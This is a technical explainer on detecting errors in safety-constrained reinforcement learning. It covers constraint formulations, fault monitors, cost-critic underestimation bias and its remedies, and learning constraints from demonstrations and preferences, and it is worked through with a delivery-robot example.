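# Detecting errors in safety-constrained reinforcement learning: how to tell that a learned policy, constraint or model has gone wrong

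## The parts of a constrained learning system and where errors arise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. At each step the system observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the rule for picking actions, called the policy, to increase the total reward. The basic method does not limit what the system may try while it learns. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a factory robot arm that could damage the plant or hurt people working nearby while it learns to assemble a new product.

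Safety-constrained reinforcement learning uses two numbers, a reward and a cost that measures harm. The system has to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its cost under a limit. With a limit, designers don't have to guess in advance how much reward a unit of harm is worth, as they would if they subtracted harm from the reward. Typical applications are robotics, driving and health care. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) also mentions fine-tuning language models to limit harmful output without losing helpfulness.

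### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard formal model is the constrained Markov decision process. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, write it for episodes of limited length, an episode being one run from a start state to an end or a time limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\le d$$

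Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and an episode $\tau$ lasts $T$ steps. The policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Together with a distribution over start states, they determine how likely each episode is. The functions $r$ and $c$ assign a reward and a non-negative cost to each step, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over episodes produced by the policy. So $J_R$ is the expected total reward, $J_C$ is the expected total cost, and $d$ is the cost limit. Achiam and colleagues use a version with no time limit, in which a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 gives step $t$ a weight of $\gamma^t$. They also allow several costs, each with its own limit.

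Many training algorithms handle the limit by penalising cost with a weight $\lambda$. They train the policy to maximise $J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-d)$, raising $\lambda$ while the estimated cost is above $d$ and lowering it while the estimate is below. The estimate often comes from a cost critic, a learned function that predicts future cumulative cost from a state and an action.

### Average, per-episode and per-step constraints

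Suppose a delivery robot works in a building full of people. Each episode is one delivery of 200 steps. The robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends too near a person, and its limit is an average cost of 2 per episode. Over 100 episodes, its cost is 0 in 95 and 30 in the other 5. The mean is $(95\times 0+5\times 30)/100=1.5$, so the robot meets its constraint even though it spends 30 steps too near people in one delivery out of twenty.

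Whether the same robot passes also depends on which constraint is used. It fails a per-episode constraint of "at most 2 in every episode", because 5 episodes exceed 2. It just passes a softer constraint that allows 5% of episodes to exceed 2, but fails one that allows 1%. It also fails a per-step constraint of "never too near a person", which it breaks at 150 of 20,000 steps, or 0.75%. That percentage sounds better than 5% of episodes, but both describe the same behaviour.

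Wachi and colleagues list seven common constraint formulations. They report that formulations whose constraints must hold with probability 1 are usually safer but earn less reward. Some algorithms aim to satisfy the constraint from the start of training, while others aim to do so only once training has converged.

The probability that the robot ever comes too near a person is at most the expected number of too-near steps, so engineers can limit the probability by limiting the average cost, with each too-near step counted as a cost of 1. But this limit can be stricter than necessary. For the delivery robot, the probability is 0.05 and the expected number is 1.5, thirty times as large. A team that wanted at most a 5% chance of the robot coming too near anyone would have to set the average limit at 0.05, and would reject this policy even though it meets the target. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues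 (2026) note more generally in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a suitable cost function can imply a limit on the probability of collision, but that the two constraints are not equivalent.

A per-episode limit is easier to convert, because it becomes a budget that runs down. The robot starts each episode with 2, every too-near step subtracts 1, and the third such step breaks the limit. This helps detection because, unlike a violation of an average constraint, the violation happens at a definite time, with 27 more bad steps still to come.

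The gap between average and worst case also appears in trained policies. Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. On one task, the policies trained with Constrained Policy Optimization had a mean cost of 19, but the worst tenth of their episodes averaged 139. (The same measure for the delivery robot is 15, since its ten worst episodes are five at 30 and five at 0.) The tasks were crowded with hazards, and no policy in that comparison kept its worst tenth within the limit. Most also exceeded the limit on average. On simulated running and walking tasks, several methods kept even the worst tenth under 25, so the average is not always meaningless, but that risk should be checked.

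### Violations and errors

A violation is an event or an average that breaks the stated constraint. An error is a fault in the policy, cost estimate, constraint, model, sensors or actuators that can cause a violation. The 2004 paper *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, makes a finer distinction in terms that are common in engineering. In that paper, a fault is the cause, an error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces, and a failure is the departure from correct service.

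Either can occur without the other. A child runs out from behind a door, the robot brakes as hard as it can, and it still spends four steps too near. Under a per-episode limit of 2 that is a violation, and there may be nothing to repair. (Under the average limit it isn't even a violation, only one bad episode among many.)

A system can have a clean record and still contain a fault. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until it produces a wrong state. Suppose the robot misjudges its distance to wheelchairs, but meets a wheelchair in only one of every 400 episodes on average. A test of 100 episodes then has a 78% chance of including no wheelchairs, in which case the faulty robot passes. Old logs can't be relied on to reveal the fault either. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, expect safety violations to be very rare in the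 logs of real systems.

### Where an error can sit

A typical policy error starts with exploration. Early in training, the system acts partly at random to find out what its options are, and the programmers decide how fast the randomness fades. If it fades too fast, the delivery robot may settle on squeezing past people in corridors because it never tried waiting. *muPRL* (2024) lists this fault as "suboptimal exploration decay" in a catalogue drawn from developers' posts about real programs. An earlier catalogue, *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021), separates faults specific to reinforcement learning from mistakes in building the neural network and from ordinary coding mistakes. All three kinds can produce a bad policy.

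The first visible sign is usually a cluster of bad episodes in the corridors, while episodes in the lobby go well. The policy may have explored the corridors too little, or they may be hard for any policy. Retraining with longer exploration is one way to find out. Low cost can also mislead, because a policy can keep its cost down by doing little of the task. In the navigation test above, the policies with a mean cost of 19 had a return of 2.9, compared with about 25 for three of the other algorithms.

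An error in the cost critic affects the policy through the multiplier $\lambda$, which sets how heavily cost is penalised. If the critic predicts a cost of 1 per episode when the true average is 3, the algorithm keeps lowering $\lambda$, and the policy drifts towards higher cost. Engineers can see a gap between the critic's predictions and the costs of fresh episodes, but chance produces gaps too. For the delivery robot, where 5% of episodes are bad, a run of 20 new episodes has a 36% chance of containing no bad ones, giving a measured mean of 0, and a 26% chance of containing two or more, giving a measured mean of at least 3.

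Running more episodes removes only the part of the estimation error that is due to chance. Mestres and colleagues prove that if their training algorithm starts from a safe policy, then with high probability and under stated assumptions, later policies exceed the limit by less than the sum of two terms, one for the estimator's bias and one for sampling error. The sampling term shrinks to zero as the number of episodes grows, but the bias term remains. Practical algorithms often accept some bias to reduce noise.

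When the error is in the constraint, the policy may be doing exactly what its designers asked. One such error is a mismatch of scales. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) states that the cost limit and the cumulative cost must be on the same scale, and notes that many tasks set the limit as a plain sum over the episode while the theory uses discounted sums. Suppose the delivery robot's engineers compare a discounted cost, with $\gamma=0.99$, to their limit of 2. A too-near step at step 150 then counts as 0.22, and a run of 30 such steps starting there counts as 5.8 instead of 30. If the robot did this in a third of its episodes, the true mean cost could be 10 while the logged mean would be 1.9, which is below the limit.

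Nothing in that log looks wrong, so the error shows up only in outside evidence, such as complaints or a separate count of close passes that exceeds the logged one. Engineers who mistake it for a policy error will retrain against the same wrong number, and the robot will behave as it did before. A constraint can also be missing, since operators often assume safety constraints without ever specifying them, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe.

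The environment model, usually a simulator, can be wrong about how people behave. If simulated pedestrians always keep walking, the robot will learn to pass behind them, which can fail when a real pedestrian stops to read a phone. This is called model mismatch. Its first sign is a jump in cost on the day the robot leaves the simulator, though an unlucky first week or a badly mounted sensor would look much the same. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, warn that some unfamiliar inputs produce predictions with little variance, so a check on the neural network's uncertainty passes them. Model mismatch can also undermine a shield (a filter that blocks or replaces unsafe actions) or a barrier certificate (a function that bounds the probability of leaving the safe set) if engineers derive it from the faulty model.

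Sensors and actuators are the parts that wear, but the policy normally receives no reading of how worn a motor or joint is, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out. A pump that loses efficiency therefore looks like a changing environment, and a fleet of unevenly worn robots looks like one noisy robot. On the delivery robot, worn brakes first appear as a growing lag between the command to stop and the stop. Engineers who watch only the cost will see it rise slowly and may attribute the rise to busier corridors.

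A faulty distance sensor can be harder to find than bad brakes because the robot may use the same sensor to navigate and to compute its cost. If the sensor overstates distances by 20 centimetres, the robot passes closer to people while its recorded cost stays flat or falls. Only comparison with a second instrument, such as a ceiling camera, will reveal the error.

### False alarm, missed detection and detection delay

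A monitor watches the running system and raises an alarm when it detects a particular fault or event. It can raise an alarm when the fault or event is absent (a false alarm) or fail to raise one when it is present (a missed detection). Detection delay, the time from the start of the fault to the first alarm, matters even if the monitor eventually detects every fault.

These quantities pull against each other because a healthy system and a faulty one produce overlapping evidence. Suppose a fault raises the delivery robot's share of bad episodes from 5% to 20%. A monitor counts the bad episodes in each batch of 20 and raises an alarm when the count reaches a threshold. If episodes are independent and the fault begins at the start of a batch, the binomial distribution gives these figures:

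| Bad episodes needed for an alarm | False alarm, per healthy batch | Missed detection, per faulty batch | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 7% | 21 episodes |
| 3 | 7.5% | 21% | 25 episodes |
| 4 | 1.6% | 41% | 34 episodes |

Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but misses more common and detection slower. Larger batches reduce both error rates. With batches of 100 and a threshold of 11, the false-alarm rate is 1.1% and the miss rate is 0.6%. But that monitor cannot raise an alarm before the hundredth episode, when the faulty robot has already made about 20 bad deliveries. The monitor with batches of 20 and a threshold of 4 allows an average of about 7 bad deliveries before it raises an alarm.

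The tolerable delay depends on what the alarm is for. Counting episodes may be enough to decide whether to recall a robot, but it doesn't help the person the robot is crowding now. Könighofer and colleagues stress that detection in a physical system must come early enough to prevent the harm, and that a component guarding the actions cannot pause the environment while it decides. A monitor that must act within an episode makes far more decisions than one that counts episodes, and it has less evidence for each because it works from only a handful of steps.

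The share of alarms that are false also depends on how rare the fault is. With a threshold of 4, a healthy robot sets off a false alarm about once in 1,260 episodes. If the fault occurs once in 10,000 episodes, staff will answer roughly eight false alarms for every true one.

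## Checking the cost estimate during training

Training is the first chance to catch an error. The cost estimate is worth checking early because the training algorithm uses it to set the penalty for harm.

### How the estimate steers training

The penalty weight $\lambda$ from the previous section is a Lagrange multiplier, so engineers call the procedure that adjusts it the Lagrangian method. It alternates between improving the policy at the current $\lambda$ and updating $\lambda$ itself:

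$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha(\hat J_C-d)\big)$$

Here $\hat J_C$ is the estimated cost and $\alpha$ is a small step size. With $\alpha=0.1$ and a limit of 2, an estimate of 6 raises $\lambda$ by 0.4, and an estimate of 1 lowers it by 0.1.

Algorithms differ in where $\hat J_C$ comes from. On-policy algorithms train on fresh episodes from the current policy, so they can use the average cost of those episodes. Off-policy algorithms also reuse steps recorded under earlier policies. They need far fewer episodes, but old episodes don't show what the current policy costs, so these algorithms usually take $\hat J_C$ from the cost critic. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if the critic's estimate is on the wrong side of the limit, $\lambda$ moves in the wrong direction. The policy update also uses the critic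 to find out which actions cost less, so a single error in the critic affects both updates.

Reward estimates can tolerate more error than cost estimates. A critic that overstates every reward by 10 still ranks the actions correctly, which is enough for choosing between them. A cost critic that understates every cost by 1 also ranks them correctly, but the algorithm compares its estimate with a fixed limit. If the limit is 2, a policy whose true cost is 2.5 would pass because its estimated cost is 1.5.

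### Why the estimate tends to be too low

The cost estimates that training relies on can be too low on average, even if the critic's errors average zero. The policy chooses actions partly for their low estimated cost, so it favours actions whose cost the critic has underestimated.

To see this, let $Q_C(s,a)$ be the true future cost of action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varepsilon_a$ be the critic's error, with mean zero. The lowest estimate in a state can't be higher than the estimate for any particular action $a$. Its average therefore can't be higher than $\mathbb{E}[Q_C(s,a)+\varepsilon_a]=Q_C(s,a)$. This holds for every action, including the one with the lowest true cost, so

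$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_a\big(Q_C(s,a)+\varepsilon_a\big)\Big]\;\le\;\min_a Q_C(s,a)$$

Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 2, and the critic's error on each is independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The four equally likely pairs of estimates are (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (3, 3). Their minimums are 1, 1, 1 and 3, which average 1.5. With four such actions, the average falls to 1.125, because the minimum is 3 only if all four errors are positive.

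The bias then spreads because the critic learns partly from its own predictions. Its training target for a step is $c+\gamma\hat Q_C(s',a')$, the step's cost plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action. An estimate that is too low at one step therefore lowers the target for the step before. If each of ten successive steps contributed an error of $-0.5$, with $\gamma=0.99$, the estimate at the first step would be about 4.8 too low.

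Selection has the strongest effect when $\lambda$ is large, which is usually when the policy is exceeding its cost limit. At $\lambda=0$, cost doesn't affect the policy update, so this source of bias disappears.

Rare costs can also make estimates too low, since a critic that has seen few of them may predict values near zero. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) found that costs were underestimated early in training on simulated navigation tasks where they were rare. The policies broke their limits during the same period, in both training and test episodes. In *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in which a safer policy produces fewer violations to learn from, which makes the safety estimate less accurate and can undo the improvement.

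### Measured bias and the MICE correction

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*. They tested Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and PID Lagrangian, a variant of the Lagrangian method that also reacts to how fast the cost is rising. They compared the critic's estimates for various states with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Both algorithms consistently and significantly underestimated cost across several environments.

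The experiment is better evidence for the bias than for its cause. CPO and PID Lagrangian shift the policy in small steps instead of picking the action with the lowest estimated cost. The paper extends its argument about minimums to such algorithms by assuming that the critic already underestimates the cost of the policy that would have resulted from using true costs. Rare costs, or a critic that lags behind a changing policy, could produce the same gap.

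Gao and colleagues' correction is Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), which adds an artificial cost near states where the policy has already incurred a real one. The algorithm stores the costly states from the previous round of episodes. For each new state $s$, it finds the ten nearest stored states $m$ and computes

$$c^I(s)=\sqrt{\sum_m \frac{\xi}{\ell(s,m)^2+\xi}},\qquad \xi=0.001$$

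where $\ell$ is the distance between the two states after the algorithm has compressed them to fewer dimensions. Ten exact matches give an artificial cost of 3.2, ten neighbours at distance 0.1 give 0.95, and ten at distance 1 give 0.10. The algorithm rescales these values and trains the critic on $c+\beta c^I+\gamma\hat Q_C(s',a')$. It sets the factor $\beta$ by comparing the critic with sampled episodes:

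$$\beta\leftarrow\max\Big(0,\;\gamma^n\big(\beta-\alpha\,\epsilon_n/c^I\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the critic's step size and $\epsilon_n$ is the critic's estimate minus the measured cost after $n$ updates. An estimate that is too low raises $\beta$, and one that is too high lowers it.

Gao and colleagues trained MICE and several established algorithms on eight simulated tasks, with six runs each and a cost limit of 25. On the four navigation tasks, MICE broke the limit less than the other algorithms and earned similar or higher reward. On the four running tasks, which had a speed limit, MICE stayed within the cost limit throughout training. The gap between its cost estimates and the measured costs also shrank towards zero. The paper shows the violations only as curves, without counts or a figure for the reduction.

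The formula for $\beta$ leaves little correction for a bias that first appears late in training, because the artificial cost fades. With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor $\gamma^n$ is below 0.01 by the 500th update. The proof that the estimates converge to the true costs requires this fading. The proof also assumes a finite set of states with a separate table entry for each state-action pair, whereas the experiments used neural networks.

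### Running the check

Any team with a simulator can make the same comparison during training. The start states are the first to check because the constraint applies to cost from the start of an episode. But averaging the gap across states can hide errors, because overestimates in some states cancel underestimates in others. Suppose 10% of the delivery robot's sampled states are in busy corridors, where the true future cost is 10 and the critic predicts 4. In the other 90%, the true cost is 0 and the critic predicts 0.67. The average gap is about zero, even though the critic underestimates the cost by 6 in the corridors, where people are at risk.

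The sample of states used to check the cost estimate should include states from recent episodes, grouped by situation, and saved states where earlier policies incurred cost. The saved states matter more as the policy improves, because a safe policy rarely revisits them. Most simulators can restart from a saved state, but with a physical robot, engineers have to recreate the situation or wait for it to recur.

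Engineers take each sampled first action in its sampled state, then run the current policy to the end of the episode. They add up the discounted costs of each run, average the totals over repeated runs, and subtract that average from the critic's estimate. A negative result means the critic's estimate is too low. The runs must use the critic's discount factor and units, and the same amount of random exploration as the policy the critic is meant to evaluate. The comparison relies on the recorded costs being correct, so it can't reveal a faulty sensor or a wrong cost label. The next section covers separate checks for those errors.

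The cost limit needs converting too if the critic uses discounted costs. Li and colleagues convert a limit for an episode of $T$ steps with

$$d=d_{\text{episode}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{T(1-\gamma)}$$

For the delivery robot, with a cost limit of 2 per episode, episodes of 200 steps and $\gamma=0.99$, this gives a discounted limit of 0.87. The conversion is exact only when cost is spread evenly over the episode, so it can't replace a count of undiscounted cost.

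The number of episodes needed depends on how much the cost varies between them. The delivery robot's cost is 30 in 5% of episodes and 0 in the rest, so its standard deviation is 6.5. Leaving discounting aside, the standard error of the measured mean is 0.65 with 100 episodes and 0.21 with 1,000. With 100 episodes, the check would reveal only gaps larger than about 1.3, which is two standard errors. Wu and colleagues used 100 episodes for a similar comparison, which was enough to reveal severe underestimation in a plain off-policy Lagrangian algorithm.

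Larger checks require many additional steps. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, an episode lasted up to 1,000 steps and a training run lasted 10 million, so 1,000 test episodes could take a tenth as many steps as the training itself. Li and colleagues reduced the number of additional steps by comparing the critic with episodes they had already recorded to evaluate the policy. A reasonable schedule is to make this comparison at every evaluation, and to run the full check after any sharp fall in $\lambda$ and before accepting the final policy.

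What to do about a gap depends mainly on whether it changes the direction in which $\lambda$ should move. These examples use the delivery robot's limit of 2, no discounting and 1,000 episodes. Two standard errors come to between 0.4 and 0.6. (The section on testing a trained policy gives more careful bounds.)

| Critic's estimate | Measured mean | Meaning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.5 | The gap is within sampling error | Continue training |
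| 0.8 | 1.5 | The critic is too low, but $\lambda$ still moves the right way | Check the difficult states and repeat the test sooner |
| 1.4 | 2.8 | $\lambda$ falls when it should rise | Pause training, update $\lambda$ from measured cost and repair the critic |
| 2.6 | 1.5 | $\lambda$ rises when it should fall | Reduce any deliberate caution in the critic |

### Warning signs in the training curves

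Between full checks, engineers can track the penalty weight, the critic's cost estimate, the measured cost and the reward. The clearest sign that the critic is underestimating cost is a penalty weight that falls towards zero while the measured cost stays above the limit. A mismatch between discounted and undiscounted cost produces the same pattern, so it's worth ruling that out before changing the critic.

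If the penalty weight keeps growing, the estimated cost is staying above the limit. If the measured cost is below the limit, the critic is overestimating the cost. If the measured cost is also above the limit, the limit may be out of reach. Li and colleagues deliberately set a limit so low that the policy would stay above it throughout training. In their driving tasks, each collision had a cost of 10 and the limit was 0.01, which allows one collision in 1,000 episodes, ignoring discounting. Other projects can set a limit this low by accident. One test is to train a second policy to minimise cost and ignore reward. If its cost falls below the limit, the limit is achievable and the fault is in the original training. If it doesn't, the limit may be impossible to meet, or the algorithm may have failed to find a safe policy that exists.

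An oscillating weight often comes from delay. Suppose the cost over five updates is 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1, with a limit of 2 and $\alpha=0.1$. The weight rises by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, stays level, then falls by 0.1. It is highest just as the cost reaches the limit, so the policy keeps reducing the cost well below the limit. The weight then falls until the cost rises above the limit again.

PID Lagrangian reduces these swings by setting

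$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\;K_P\Delta+K_I I+K_D\partial\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is the current excess over the limit, $I$ is the accumulated excess and $\partial$ is the latest rise in cost, counted as zero if the cost fell. The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of each term. The plain method uses only the accumulated excess, which is why it responds late.

Noise in the critic can also make the weight oscillate, by moving the estimate back and forth across the limit. The measured cost helps distinguish this from delay. If it stays steady while the estimate and $\lambda$ jump around, the critic is the more likely cause. If all three swing together, delay is more likely, and gentler updates may be enough. Wu and colleagues added a penalty on the squared distance from the limit, and saw severe oscillations when they removed it.

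Engineers should plot training and test cost separately, because off-policy algorithms often explore with a different policy from the one used in testing. In Li and colleagues' overtaking task, two algorithms had 97 and 99 collisions in 2,000 test episodes. During training, the first had 3,215 collisions and road departures and the second had 1,665. The test results alone would not reveal that difference, which matters a lot if training happens on a real road.

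### Comparing the remedies

A common remedy is to train several critics and use an upper bound on their estimates. Wu and colleagues give the critics different starting weights and replace the single estimate with

$$\hat Q_C^{\text{UCB}}=\text{mean}+k\times\text{standard deviation}$$

Suppose four critics estimate a cost of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5, and the limit is 2. The mean is 1.75, which is within the limit, and the standard deviation is 0.56. Adding $k$ standard deviations to the mean gives an upper bound of 2.03 for $k=0.5$ and 2.87 for $k=2$, both over the limit. When Wu and colleagues set $k=0$, violations rose significantly, and on two tasks the final policy still exceeded its cost limit.

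A simpler version takes the highest estimate, which is 2.5 here. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the maximum of four critics when its shield checks whether an action is safe, and calls this a heuristic. Gao and colleagues compared MICE with the maximum of two critics on two navigation tasks. Taking the maximum reduced underestimation but didn't remove it, because the two critics' errors remained correlated. MICE's estimates were closer to the measured costs, and it kept to the limit better, though the same team designed MICE.

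An ensemble can raise the cost estimate for a situation that the robot has never met, but only if the critics' estimates differ there. Li and colleagues warn that their own critics may give similar estimates for unfamiliar inputs because they learn in highly correlated ways, so a small spread between critics doesn't prove that they are right. MICE doesn't need the critics to differ, but its memory contains only hazards that the policy has already met. If the delivery robot has never crowded a wheelchair user, MICE adds cost to that situation only if it resembles a stored one.

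Both remedies are hard to calibrate when a team trains only on old records and can't run the new policy. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) raises the estimated cost of unsafe actions and of actions outside the data. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combines pessimistic cost estimates with a penalty for straying from the behaviour in the records. Both methods guard against underestimating cost, but without new episodes a team can't directly measure whether they add too much caution or too little.

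### Does the correction make the policy too cautious?

An inflated cost estimate rules out some safe policies, possibly including the best one. To counter this, *Safety Modulation* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) penalises large cost predictions during training and caps the predicted future cost at the limit when using it to adjust the reward. A drawback of the cap is that, with a limit of 25, an action at the start of an episode receives the same adjustment whether its predicted cost is 25 or 100.

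The objection is right about indiscriminate caution. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, raising $k$ generally lowered cost, but setting it too high also limited reward. When Gao and colleagues replaced MICE's artificial cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, reward fell. Violations were also more frequent with 5 than with 3, so a larger constant didn't reliably improve safety. MICE, which concentrates the extra cost near known hazards, earned more reward with fewer violations than the constants did.

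The loss can be large, as in the overtaking task. The policy with 97 collisions ran out of time in 887 of its 2,000 test episodes (44%), while the one with 99 collisions never did. Both algorithms used the same kind of cautious critic but explored differently, so a cautious critic doesn't always produce a policy that runs out of time. However, Li and colleagues trained each algorithm only once on this task, so the gap might differ in another run.

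Wu and colleagues also tested their method on a real advertising platform, where the policy placed bids for advertisers to maximise their total payments while meeting each advertiser's target return. In the fourth week, their method brought in payments of 226 (in scaled units) and missed the target return in 17.3% of cases, which is still a high rate. The best of four other algorithms brought in 96 and missed the target in 19.5%. Caution evidently didn't prevent high reward, but the algorithms differed in other ways too, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the upper bound.

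A team can start with a modest $k$ (Wu and colleagues used 0.5 on most tasks) and adjust it using the measured gap. If the upper bound is still below the measured cost, $k$ is too small. If the bound is well above the measured cost and reward has stopped improving, it is worth trying a smaller $k$ and then rechecking the difficult states.

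## Checking whether the constraint itself is right

The checks in the previous section rely on the recorded costs being correct. If those costs measure the wrong harm, a policy can satisfy its constraint and still be unsafe.

The cost function may miss a harm. The delivery robot's cost counts the steps it takes too near a person, so a robot that blocks a fire exit while it waits for people to pass has a cost of zero. The limit may also be wrong. Suppose the building's manager would accept two steps a day too near people, but an engineer sets the limit to two per episode. If each delivery is an episode, a robot that makes 50 deliveries a day can take 100 steps a day too near people and stay within the limit.

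*TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) points out that whoever writes a cost function has to anticipate every unsafe behaviour. The alternative is to learn the constraint from expert demonstrations or from people's judgements about which behaviour is safer. A learned constraint can be inaccurate too, and its errors are harder to spot because there is no written rule to read.

### Learning constraints from demonstrations

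Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers a constraint from demonstrations by experts who respect it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-step loop. The algorithm trains a policy to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraint, which at first forbids nothing. It then forbids places that the policy visits and the experts don't. The loop ends when the policy reproduces the demonstrations.

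A small grid shows what this procedure can and can't learn. A robot travels from S to G, moving up, down, left or right, and loses one point per step.

| S | x | G |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | c |
| d | e | f |

The direct route through x takes two steps, but every expert goes through a, b and c, which takes four. The algorithm's first policy goes through x. Since no expert does, the algorithm forbids x. The next policy takes the experts' route, and the loop ends.

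The experts gave up two points to avoid x, which is good evidence that it is forbidden. There is no such evidence about d, e and f. Any route through them takes at least six steps, so the experts would avoid them whether or not they were forbidden. Each of the three cells could be allowed or forbidden, which leaves $2^3=8$ constraints that explain the experts' choices equally well.

Algorithms usually pick the smallest set of constraints that explains the data, as *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes. Here that set contains only x. Suppose e is the top of a staircase and the robot has a delivery to make at f. Three of the shortest routes avoid x, but two of those cross e. Forbidding every cell the experts never entered would keep the robot off the stairs, but it would also forbid f and make the delivery impossible.

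More demonstrations help only as far as engineers know how often experts take a worse route. The usual maximum-entropy model gives a route $\tau$ with total reward $R(\tau)$ the probability

$$P(\tau\mid\phi)=\frac{\phi(\tau)\,e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'}\phi(\tau')\,e^{\beta R(\tau')}}$$

where $\phi(\tau)$ is 1 if the constraint allows the route and 0 otherwise, and a larger $\beta$ means more consistent experts. If only x is forbidden, and no route revisits a cell, the experts have one four-step route and three six-step routes. At $\beta=1$, they should take the short one 71% of the time. If e is forbidden too, the short route is the only one left. Ten demonstrations on the short route therefore favour forbidding e by 30 to 1. At $\beta=3$, the same ten demonstrations favour it by only 1.08 to 1. Almost all the evidence about e comes from an assumption about the experts' mistakes.

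The inferred constraint also depends on the reward. If the penalty for entering x were four points instead of one, the direct route would lose five points, and experts would avoid it without any rule. Liu and colleagues explain that this is why most algorithms assume the reward is known. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that demonstrations determine the reward less precisely when a safety constraint restricts the experts.

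Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, propose a method for learning constraints from safe demonstrations alone. It learns how the system moves, generates behaviour near the demonstrations that would have earned more reward, and treats that behaviour as forbidden. On the grid, it would generate the route through x. It couldn't determine whether d, e or f is forbidden, because no route through them earns more than the experts' route.

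### Learning constraints from preferences

Comparing two episodes takes less effort than demonstrating a task. In preference learning, people pick the safer episode of each pair and may also label each episode as safe or unsafe. The usual model, called Bradley–Terry, gives each episode a learned cost $\hat C$ and predicts the choice with

$$P(\tau_1\text{ preferred to }\tau_2)=\sigma\big(\hat C(\tau_2)-\hat C(\tau_1)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

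Training adjusts $\hat C$ to match people's choices. The safe and unsafe labels fix the limit at zero, so safe episodes should score at or below zero and unsafe ones above it.

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, identify a flaw in using this model for constraints. It learns which episodes are worse, but a constraint on the average also depends on how much worse they are. One collision tends to lead to others, so costs are often heavy-tailed, with a few extremely bad episodes. The learned costs tend to be symmetric, so they don't reflect how much those episodes raise the average.

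Suppose a delivery robot has a cost of 0 in 90% of episodes and 30 in the other 10%. Its mean cost is 3, which exceeds the limit of 2. Relative to the limit, the two costs are $-2$ and $+28$, with a mean of $+1$. A preference model might score the episodes $-2$ and $+2$ instead. It would rank and label every episode correctly, but the mean score would be $-1.6$, so the unsafe policy would count as safe. The model would detect the violation only if it scored the bad episodes above 18. Raising the score that far would barely reduce the training loss, because with a gap of 4 the model already predicts people's choices with 98.2% confidence.

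The paper's remedy, Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning (PbCRL), adds a "dead zone" of width $\delta$ above the limit. For an unsafe episode, the training loss becomes $-\log\sigma(\hat C-\delta)$ instead of $-\log\sigma(\hat C)$, which pushes the score up more strongly. With $\delta=1$, the gradient for an unsafe episode that scores 2 has magnitude 0.27 instead of 0.12. The paper proves that, from the same starting point, unsafe episodes always end with higher scores than under the standard loss.

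The proof gives the direction of the correction but not its size, so the case for PbCRL depends on its experiments. In the robot example, raising the bad episodes' score by 1 moves the mean only from $-1.6$ to $-1.5$. PbCRL also adjusts $\delta$ during policy training until the predicted share of unsafe episodes matches the labelled share, but that wouldn't help here because both shares are already 10%.

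Li and colleagues compared PbCRL with three alternatives: the standard preference model, training on the true cost, and RLSF, an earlier method that learns a yes-or-no cost for each step. They trained each policy five times and allowed 20,000 label queries for each method that learned its constraint. In the simulated robot and driving tasks, a program with access to the true cost supplied the labels. The true costs at the end of training on three navigation tasks were:

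| Task and limit | Trained on true cost | Standard preference model | PbCRL | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 | 8.2 |
| Push, 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 | 20.1 |
| Button, 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 | 4.3 |

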